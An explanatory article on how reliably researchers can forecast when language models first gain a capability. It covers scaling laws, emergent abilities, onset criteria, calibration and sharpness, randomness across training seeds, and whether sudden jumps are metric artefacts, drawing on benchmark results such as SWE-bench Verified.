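# How reliable are forecasts of when AI models will gain a capability?

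## What an onset forecast is and how one is checked

An onset forecast is a prediction of when an AI model will first be able to do something. It can be given as a point in one model's training, a model size or a calendar date. Interest in these forecasts comes largely from concerns about safety. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that sudden jumps in dangerous capabilities could leave too little time to prepare. Most of the evidence concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

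In February 2025, for example, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues estimated in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* when AI agents (language models that work through a task with tools such as a code editor) would solve 90% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. This is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. It consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects; the agent edits the code, and automatic tests check whether the edit works (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). The best estimate was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The forecast would have missed if agents had first reached 90% before October 2025 or had not reached it by the end of September 2027.

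The forecast did well. The AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April 2026, a week after the end of March. *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the model's score as 93.9%, against 80.8% for Anthropic's next-best model. But Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. If the event is the release of a model that any customer can use, the date moves to 9 June 2026 at the latest, when AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced general access to Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (van Weelie, 2026) gives Fable 5's score as 95.0%. Both dates fall inside the forecast's interval, so the ambiguity did not affect the result in this case.

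Scores depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026 with the best publicly known set-ups, but only in January 2028 with a plain set-up and a few tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their plain set-up and 62.2% in the best public one. The forecast of the score came true, but agents may not have had by then the software skill that people infer from it. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark because models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions during training.

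### Scale, loss and emergence

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. At each training step, an algorithm compares the model's predictions on a batch of text with the actual next tokens and slightly adjusts the parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the model's output. The pretraining loss is the average error of these predictions, measured in nats, a logarithmic unit. When the loss falls by one nat, the probability the model gives the correct token rises by a factor of about 2.7, on a geometric average. Scale refers to the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute, which researchers count in arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Developers have mostly increased all three together.

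Loss falls so regularly with scale that researchers can fit a curve, called a scaling law, to small models and use it to predict the loss of a much larger one. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. Scores on particular tasks are often less regular. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a graph, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) write in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that researchers use this definition most, but that some complexity scientists want evidence of a new mechanism inside the model before they call an ability emergent.

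Onset is the first point at which a model meets a fixed criterion for having a capability. Emergence is an onset that looks sudden. A capability that improves gradually also has an onset, which people may want to forecast just as much.

Wei and colleagues describe an arithmetic test with three-digit sums and two-digit products. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped only at about 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters. Language models therefore don't all learn arithmetic at the same scale, and Wei and colleagues stress that changes such as better training data can bring an onset forward.

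Emergence is hard to forecast because scores stay flat before the capability appears, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. Suppose four models of increasing size score 25%, 26%, 25% and 25% on a test with four options per question. Those scores are consistent with a capability that appears in the next model up, one that appears at a hundred times the compute, and one that never appears. Word in Context, a test of word meaning, is a real example. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on it, and its developers suspected the architecture and suggested training a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, which kept GPT-3's general design but used about eight times the compute, and PaLM scored above chance.

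A model can improve at a task while its score stays flat. Wei and colleagues found that on six emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved with scale even among models whose accuracy was near random. This fits the objection, restated in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing metrics. But they could not use the improving loss to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the risk to developers scaling up because they can count on a larger model being better overall, while being unable to tell in advance which specific capabilities it will have.

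### Steps, scale and dates

Forecasts of onset within a single training run are measured in training steps. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained small language models and recorded when each became able to continue a passage that repeats earlier text. The forecasts use a precursor, an internal change that comes before the capability and helps produce it. Here, the precursor is a component that links each token to the one before it. When the component's strength passes a set level, Howe's rule predicts onset 825 to 1,125 steps later. This kind of rule can be applied only once training has begun.

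Other forecasters measure small models and predict the compute, parameter count or pretraining loss at which a capability will appear in larger ones. These forecasts don't cover when, or whether, anyone will build a model that large.

Forecasts of calendar dates have to cover that as well. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict a model's general rating, which comes from users' votes between pairs of answers, from its release date. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from the rating. They suggest that release date works as a predictor because it reflects both growing compute and better algorithms. It also reflects companies' decisions about what to release, as the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 illustrate. Governments can plan around dates, but forecasts of dates have the most ways to go wrong. A scale forecast could be exactly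 right while a date derived from it is years off because spending on training slowed down.

### The criterion for the event

A forecast on any of these axes needs a criterion, consisting of a test, a threshold and a rule for handling noise. One invented example is a training run, again with a four-option test where guessing scores 25%.

| Training step | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 |
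|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 25% | 26% | 24% | 33% | 54% | 48% | 73% | 91% |

With a threshold of 30%, onset comes at step 40,000. With 50%, it comes at step 50,000, or at step 70,000 if the criterion requires two evaluations in a row above 50%, because the score dips at step 60,000. With 90%, it comes at step 80,000. A forecast of "between steps 45,000 and 60,000" is right under only one of these four criteria. A forecaster who can choose the criterion after seeing the results can make many wrong forecasts count as right.

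The choice of threshold matters less when the curve is steeper. If the score had gone from 25% to 95% between two neighbouring evaluations, every threshold in between would have put the onset at the same step. Sudden onsets tend to be harder to predict than gradual ones but easier to date afterwards.

Published forecasts depend on the same choices. Howe counts the copying ability as present once the model's advantage on repeated text reaches 2 nats, roughly a sevenfold gain in the probability of the right token, on two consecutive evaluations. An earlier criterion, half of each run's maximum, failed when one model produced an outlier late in training. A forecaster also couldn't have applied it during a run, because the maximum isn't known until the run ends. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) also predicts onset from a precursor, and defines onset as the first crossing of 0.5 on a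 scale from 0 to 1. Dong repeated the analysis with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 and with two ways of interpolating between saved versions of a model. Across the six combinations of threshold and interpolation method, the median error on held-out models ranged from 4.4% to 13.0%, so the definition of onset alone could nearly triple the error.

Pimpale and colleagues call the 90% mark on SWE-bench Verified "an arbitrary marker of strong performance". The website Agentpedia lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6%, which would pass a threshold of 85% but misses 90% by a margin few users would notice.

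### What counts as a good forecast

*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes point forecasts, which give a single number, from probabilistic forecasts, which also convey the forecaster's uncertainty. "Onset at step 50,000" is a point forecast. It will almost never be exactly right, so checking it means measuring how far off it was. "Onset between steps 45,000 and 60,000, with 90% confidence" is an interval, and onset either falls within it or doesn't. "A 70% chance of onset before step 60,000" is a probability, which no single outcome can refute.

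Checking probabilities takes a series of cases, which show whether the forecasts are calibrated. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) calls a method calibrated if events "declared to have probability p occur with relative frequency p". If a forecaster gives each of twenty onsets a 70% chance, about fourteen should happen. For intervals, the corresponding check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. A forecaster's 90% intervals for ten training runs should contain about nine of the ten onsets; if they contain only five, the forecaster is overconfident. Howe's intervals contained nine in one test on new runs and ten in another, about as many as they should, but ten runs are too few to distinguish 90% coverage from, say, 80%.

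A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. Someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore say that forecasts should also be sharp, meaning as concentrated as possible, subject to calibration. Unlike calibration, sharpness can be measured without knowing the outcomes. In Howe's main set of 30 runs, onset came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Forecasting that whole range for every run would have been correct each time, but nobody could have used it to predict which runs would be early. Howe's intervals were 300 steps wide, about a sixth of that range. By contrast, Pimpale and colleagues gave a forecast that may well prove correct but rules out very little. Their 95% interval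 for the date at which agents would match experts on RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, spans nearly eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033.

Lead time, how far ahead of the onset the forecast arrives, also matters. Howe compared the precursor with a simpler alarm based on the training loss. The two ranked the runs from early to late equally well, but the precursor gave a median warning of 975 steps and the loss alarm gave 50, by which time the capability was already forming. Forecasts with longer lead times are usually less sharp. In *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, the midday forecasts became less sharp as they reached further ahead.

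A forecaster can also raise a false alarm by predicting an onset that never comes. Measuring how often this happens requires negative runs, in which the capability fails to appear. Howe had to create these runs, for instance by removing all repetition from the training text so that learning to copy would not help the models.

### Old data and new data

The same hit rate can mean different things depending on what the forecaster could have known. In held-out validation, researchers fit a method on part of the existing data and check it on the rest. Howe used 15 runs to set the width of the intervals, then tested them on 15 others that differed only in their random seeds, which determine the starting values and data order. All 15 onsets fell inside the intervals.

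A backtest is held-out validation with the data split by date. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted their methods on the oldest group to predict the next, then on the two oldest to predict the third, and so on. The method behind the March 2026 estimate had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Some of the backtest periods were as short as two months, but the forecast reached thirteen months ahead, so the backtest gave little evidence about errors that far ahead.

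In a prospective test, the forecaster fixes the prediction, the event and the scoring before the outcomes exist. Howe fixed the rule before training ten new runs of a wider model and ten in a different artificial language, which produced the nine and ten hits mentioned above. The SWE-bench estimate also concerned models not yet released. Prospective tests are slower and rarer, but they deserve more weight because a researcher who already has the outcomes can unintentionally tune a method to fit them.

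### Where researchers disagree

There are four main views on how far to trust onset forecasts. Sceptics hold that nobody can reliably forecast the onset of a particular capability, because scores at chance show no trend to extend and new training methods disrupt the trends that do exist. Researchers who forecast from weaker models reply that a finer measurement, or a little extra training on the task, can reveal progress that the ordinary score hides. Those who study single training runs rely on precursors inside the model, which can appear well before the capability does. Forecasters who predict dates extend benchmark trends or collect expert judgements, because they think a wide range of dates is more useful than no date.

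## The case that onset cannot be forecast reliably

Sceptics argue that the trends behind onset forecasts often bend, reverse or fail to form. They also argue that onset is partly random. Two models trained in the same way can gain a capability at different sizes, and one may never gain it. Better curve fitting might help with bent trends, but it can't remove this randomness.

### Irregular trends

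Forecasters working from smaller models often predict a larger model's pretraining loss, then convert that loss into a score on a task. The conversion is easy if scores follow the loss along a smooth curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often this happens, using results from Gadre and colleagues. Gadre's team had trained language models at different scales on several bodies of text and tested them on 46 tasks. Scores improved predictably on 18 of the tasks (39%), falling close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Scores on the other 28 did not, and the paper sorts those tasks into five groups.

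| Scaling behaviour | What happens to the score as the loss falls | What small models reveal about larger ones |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along a smooth curve | The curve extends to larger models |
| Inverse | It gets worse | The direction, for as long as the decline lasts |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction | Possibly the wrong direction |
| Noisy | It improves, with wide scatter | The direction, but little about the size at onset |
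| Trendless | It shows no clear relation to the loss | Nothing |
| Breakthrough | It follows an S-shape, flat and then steep | Little, if they all lie on the flat part |

Lourie, Hu and Cho got the 39% by sorting curves by shape, so it is not a success rate for onset forecasts. A noisy but rising trend can still support a forecast with a wide interval, and a task on which models never improve has no onset to forecast. But forecasters often can't tell from small models which group a task belongs to, because those models may all score near chance on both breakthrough tasks and trendless ones.

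Trends also depend on seemingly harmless choices, such as which text researchers use to measure loss. To compare models trained on different text, researchers measure each model's loss on a shared validation set, a sample of text kept out of training. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss when the validation text came from C4, but the C4 models scored higher when it was computer code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, which tests how well a model predicts the continuation of a passage, the two sets of models followed the same curve with the C4 validation text and separate curves with the code. Only the measured loss changed between these comparisons, not the models or their scores, so a forecast such as "onset at a loss of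 2.5" means little without specifying the validation text.

The trend for a task can also depend on the experimental set-up. Lourie, Hu and Cho found ten tasks that both Gadre and colleagues and a second group had used, and three of them behaved differently in the two studies. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, showed a clean trend in one study and a trend that changed direction in the other, where the questions had fewer answer options. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in one study but not in the other, which covered too narrow a range of losses for the trend to be visible. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from limited data or inconsistent testing, which researchers can fix. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept this, describing the trends as unreliable "under current practice" and comparing the situation to the early years of neural networks,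 when training was notoriously difficult and not yet routine.

### Why a sharp break defeats extrapolation

Breakthrough tasks pose a problem that more careful testing may not solve. Their curves contain a structural break, a point beyond which a different trend applies. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed an equation for such curves. With a single break, it is:

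y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is the model's error and x is whatever the developer increases, such as model size or the amount of data. The constant a is the lowest error the model can reach, and b sets the height of the curve. On logarithmic axes, c₀ is the slope before the break and c₁ is the change in slope after it. The break lies at x = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper.

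All the information about the break is in the last bracket. When x is well below d, x/d is a small fraction. If the break is sharp, 1/f is a large power, so (x/d)^(1/f) is practically zero and the bracket is practically 1. The data then look practically the same as they would if there were no break.

Suppose c₁ is 2. With a gradual break (f = 1), a model a tenth of the way to the break has 17% less error above the floor than it would have without the break, and a model halfway there has 56% less, so a forecaster could detect the bend. With a sharp break (f = 0.1), the reduction is only about two parts in a hundred billion at a tenth of the way and 0.02% at the halfway point, and random variation between training runs would hide both.

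Caballero and colleagues measured how close to a break the data must come before a forecaster can predict the curve beyond it. They trained small models to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples and averaging more than a thousand seeds at each size. The break came at about 415 examples. Their equation predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fitted points included training sets of at least 720 examples, well past the break. Even when they simulated the curve without noise, as if averaging infinitely many runs, they needed points up to 415 examples.

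The method could therefore predict how a climb would continue but not when it would start. The first part of the climb may be enough to forecast onset if onset means 90% accuracy, but the forecast would come too late if onset means the first score clearly above chance.

A more recent result is slightly more encouraging. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the equation to several quantities at once, such as model size and training steps, and tested it on sparse parity. In this task, a network sees 40 bits and has to work out whether the number of ones among four of them is odd or even, without being told which four. Networks make no visible progress for the first few hundred steps. The extended equation accurately extrapolated the average of more than 100 seeds, but the fitted points again had to lie close enough to the break. Forecasters can't check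 that condition in advance, because they don't yet know where the break is.

### Randomness between training runs

Averaging over a hundred or a thousand seeds also hides the variation between runs, which the other sceptical argument is about. Most scaling curves show one training run at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models at each size, identical except for their seeds.

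Zhao and colleagues trained models of different sizes on two tasks, using 200 random seeds at each size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to produce sequences of 60. At many sizes the results had two peaks, because one group of models had learned a method that worked on longer problems, another had not, and few fell between them. On the counting task, the runs with seed 93 showed a sudden jump in performance as size increased, while those with seed 205 showed a nearly straight line. The same seed gives unrelated starting values in models of different sizes, so each series was a string of separate draws, and luck determined whether it looked like emergence.

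As the addition models grew, their most common score jumped from low to high, much like the jumps in published scaling curves. Over the same sizes, the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs both mostly rose gradually. Each run falls into either the low-scoring or the high-scoring group, so results from single runs can jump between model sizes even when the probability of success rises smoothly.

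Size still mattered, since the smallest addition models never succeeded. Successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers or two attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). On the counting task, models with one layer failed at every width, even though they were nearly perfect on sequences of the length they had trained on. Each skill does seem to have a minimum size, but it can be well below the size at which most runs succeed. Someone who trains one model per size could easily mistake that larger size for the minimum.

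#### The objection about metrics

The two peaks might be an artefact of strict scoring. If a model gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right 95% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right only 13% of the time. At 99% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 67% of the time. Small differences in per-digit accuracy could therefore make runs look like two distinct groups.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. They took the model's highest loss on any token in each answer, then averaged these losses over all answers. The runs still formed two groups, even though this measure has no threshold.

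An experiment on grammar by Zhao and colleagues suggests why. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both of two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main one. Only the second rule produces a correct question from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". On such sentences, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. These models had learned different rules, so a finer metric would have revealed little in between.

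#### Evidence from language models

Repeating full-scale training of larger models hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper substitute. They took Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They trained 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model on each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. The loss also split at 10%, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or better with every seed at the 10% mixture.

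This is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning than it first appears. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the main difference between the groups was whether a copy had learned to answer in the required format. Resetting two parts of a trained model is also very different from training a new one. The experiment shows that the two-peaked pattern can occur in a real language model, but it doesn't show how common the pattern is among frontier models.

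*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided the second problem by studying complete pretraining runs. The runs covered ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the training step at which this happened still varied between seeds. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next, so the onset was sudden on a continuous measure too.

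Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. When they copied the patterns of a few attention heads from just after the jump into the version from just before it, the earlier version recovered most of the later version's performance. This explains what the model learned in successful runs, but it doesn't help predict which runs will succeed or when.

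How random training looks depends on what researchers measure. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) also studied 50 Pythia runs, ten seeds at each of five sizes over the same range. It found training highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outliers. But it looked at broad measures such as benchmark performance, whereas Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested single prompts. An average over many questions can be steady even if models gain the individual skills behind it in a different order in each run. Randomness should therefore affect forecasts of an overall benchmark score less than forecasts of one specific ability.

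### What one run at each scale can show

Suppose a capability has a 20% chance of appearing in a small model, and a 40%, 60% and 80% chance in three successively larger ones. Models that gain the capability score 90% on a test, and those that don't score 5%. A developer trains one model at each size.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many seeds | Chance that the developer first sees the capability here |
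|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 32% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 29% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 15% |

In the remaining 4% of cases, all four models fail. The average score rises by 17 points at every step, but the developer sees only four individual scores, each either 5% or 90%. The most likely sequence is two failures followed by two successes, which looks like clear emergence at size 3. There is also a 39% chance that some larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. If a second developer repeats the experiment with new seeds, the two will disagree about the size at onset three times out of four.

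In a case like this, the statement "the capability will appear at size 3" can't reliably be called true or false until someone trains the model. The best possible forecast before training is a 60% chance at size 3, and one run can't show whether that figure was right. If one forecaster says 60% and another says 90%, a success favours the second by only 1.5 to 1. A failure favours the first by 4 to 1, which is stronger evidence but far from decisive. No developer is likely to train a frontier model ten times to test a forecast, and even ten runs would leave doubt, because if the true chance is 60%, eight or more of them would succeed about one time in six.

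This argument is weaker outside the range of model sizes where success is uncertain. If the chance of success is 1% or 99%, a yes-or-no forecast will usually be right. Nobody has measured how wide the uncertain range is for frontier models, and small samples can make it look narrower than it is. Ten successes out of ten, as in the larger Pythia models, are still compatible with a true rate of about 75%. Forecasts for individual seeds, such as Howe's, come too late to help a developer decide whether to start a run.

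### The reply from better-tuned experiments

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) have since qualified part of the sceptical case. They argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that researchers have found small models unreliable largely because they tuned the models badly. Tuning means choosing hyperparameters before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. If small models fall short of their best possible loss by varying amounts, their results scatter and the scaling law disappears from the data.

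Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. No law was visible with 4 hyperparameter configurations at each size, and with 16 it was still too noisy to estimate. The law was clear with 64 configurations but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

Small models need this much searching because good configurations are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore have about a 28% chance of including at least one such configuration for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. But small models take little compute to train. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536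 runs with 4 million.

Poor tuning could thus have made some earlier trends look irregular when they weren't. How much of the 61% it explains is unknown, because Lourie and colleagues improved the forecasts of pretraining loss and did not repeat the analysis of the 46 tasks. The argument from randomness also still holds, because Zhao and colleagues found their two groups among models with identical hyperparameters. Better settings might make success more likely, but whether a given model succeeded would still depend partly on chance.

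#### From loss to capability

Accurately predicting a model's loss helps forecast its capabilities only if loss is related to capabilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on what they call the perplexity–capability correspondence, the claim that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss.

Their main support is *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 6,000 saved versions of models. It plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to test questions, then changed one part of the training at a time. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the model's size or optimiser settings hardly moved it, and neither did replacing a transformer, the standard design for language models, with the very different Mamba architecture.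 *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that runs with several model sizes and several ways of stretching a limited supply of data all fell on one curve.

These studies don't show how to forecast onset while accuracy is still near chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, which followed the curve even on a science test where the Mamba model's accuracy never rose above chance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* also used a loss-based measure for hard tasks, such as school mathematics and programming, because accuracy was close to random. Wei and colleagues found with their six emergent tasks that a smooth curve of this kind doesn't show where accuracy will start to rise.

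There are also exceptions to the correspondence:

- *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that openly available models with the same validation loss can perform differently on particular tasks. This is compatible with the claim if the models trained on different data.
- *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes models that reached the same training loss but differed in reasoning, depending on their structure, learning rate and starting values. Tasks that relied on memorised facts were largely insensitive to the training settings.
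- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. After further training on reasoning tasks, models with a lower pretraining loss sometimes did worse. This happened in three of the five groups of models.

The last two are harder to reconcile with the claim because they point to training choices other than the data. They also concern reasoning, which matters more for most forecasts of dangerous capabilities than the easier tests where the correspondence looks strongest.

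Zhao and colleagues found that the distribution of their language models' training loss across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, while the distribution of MMLU results had several. Models with nearly the same loss could evidently differ in whether they had a particular skill. Baherwani and colleagues favour an explanation that fits both findings: a model learns many separate skills, each of them suddenly, and the loss reflects their total. If a model has an independent 50% chance of learning each of 10,000 skills, the total will usually be within about 1% of 5,000, but whether it learns any one skill is still a matter of chance. The loss could therefore predict a model's general level very well but be a poor guide to when it will gain a particular capability.

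#### How small errors grow

Lourie and colleagues recommend their method for choosing between model designs, not for forecasting capabilities. If two models train on the same data, the one that reaches a given loss with less compute should also reach the associated capabilities with less compute, whatever those turn out to be. They write that once the data change, small experiments have "limited ability to predict large-scale outcomes". Developers who improve their data between model generations would therefore lose the link between loss and capability that the forecast depends on.

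Extrapolating far beyond the tested sizes is unreliable even with fixed data. The scaling laws extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude. When Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to independent samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data and then spread apart. The main cause was uncertainty about the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model becomes. Small models' losses are too far above it to estimate it precisely. This uncertainty affected the ranking of two transformer designs. The design that did worse at every tested size appeared to overtake the other eventually if each had its own irreducible loss, but never if they shared one.

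For an onset forecast, a small error in the loss can become a large error in the compute. Take two invented laws, where C is compute as a multiple of the smallest run:

- Law A: loss = 1.70 + 1.00 × C^(−0.15)
- Law B: loss = 1.80 + 0.90 × C^(−0.17)

From C = 1 to C = 10, the losses predicted by Law A and Law B never differ by more than 0.002 nats, so a forecaster with data from that range could hardly tell the laws apart. If a capability appears when the loss reaches 1.90, its onset is at about 46,000 times the compute of the smallest run under Law A and about 410,000 times under Law B, nine times as much.

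## The case for forecasting from weaker models

Some forecasts from weaker models use measures other than the loss. Many researchers think a model can make measurable progress on a task while it still seems to be guessing, and that the usual way of scoring answers hides this progress. If they are right, forecasters can extend a trend before the capability appears, provided they use a measure that shows the progress.

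### How scoring can produce a jump

The best-known version of the argument is in Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). It starts with a family of models whose loss falls smoothly with size. If a model with N parameters has a loss of (N/c)^α per token, with α negative, its chance of getting a single token right is:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

This also rises smoothly. But many tests give credit only when the whole answer matches. If the answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the model's accuracy is about p^L. For an answer of five tokens, the numbers are:

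| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match accuracy (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 0.24% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The chance of getting each token right rises by 20 percentage points at every step, and the number of wrong tokens falls just as steadily, but exact-match accuracy barely moves at first and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, the second model would score zero nearly four times out of five, so it would look no better than the first.

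Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, the models improved suddenly on answers of four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must change to reach the right answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer at about the rate that p^L implies.

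They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests with 39 preferred metrics. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, only four of these metrics showed any emergence, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Google's LaMDA models showed emergence on some multiple-choice tasks, but it disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options. The team also made small image-processing networks appear to gain an ability suddenly by choosing a harsh metric.

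Berti and colleagues reject the conclusion that emergent abilities "evaporate". They also object to part of the BIG-Bench analysis, which used a formula to detect emergence and counted only scores above 100, a threshold they consider very strict.

A more basic objection is that people often care about the harsh metric. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, says that a model's usefulness depends on this nonlinear metric, and that some tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, have no obvious smooth substitute. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, headed part of its summary of the research "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". This goes well beyond the evidence, because the researchers knew where the jumps were before they chose a smoother metric. The DeepMind paper also warns of this kind of hindsight bias.

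Forecasting the smooth metric isn't enough to forecast accuracy on whole answers. A forecaster can extrapolate p and raise it to the power L, but the result is only approximate because errors within an answer aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. Small mistakes in p also produce larger mistakes in the predicted accuracy. If a forecaster expects p to reach 90% and it reaches 93%, the formula gives an accuracy of 23% on a 20-token answer instead of 12%.

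### Multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice questions have short answers, so p^L can't explain why scores on them are hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) took up this problem. The team, which included all three researchers behind the 2023 paper, tested five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely models' scores followed their training compute at each stage of the calculation that turns a model's raw probabilities into a mark.

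The first stage is the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a science test, this had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. The next stage is the probability of the correct answer relative to the other options, and here only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. The final stage marks the model right if it gives the correct option the highest probability, which weakened the correlation further.

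Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict mostly because it also depends on the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 6% and 8%, so it gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct answer three times the probability. To predict accuracy, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too. The team found signs that this might be possible. Their results also weaken the advice to switch to a continuous metric, because the Brier score, which is continuous, correlated with compute no better than the relative probability from which it is calculated, and if anything slightly worse.

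### Jumps that survive a change of metric

On some tasks, even a continuous metric stays flat for a long time. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted the models' scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss. Scores on eight tests improved from the start. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. Those four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

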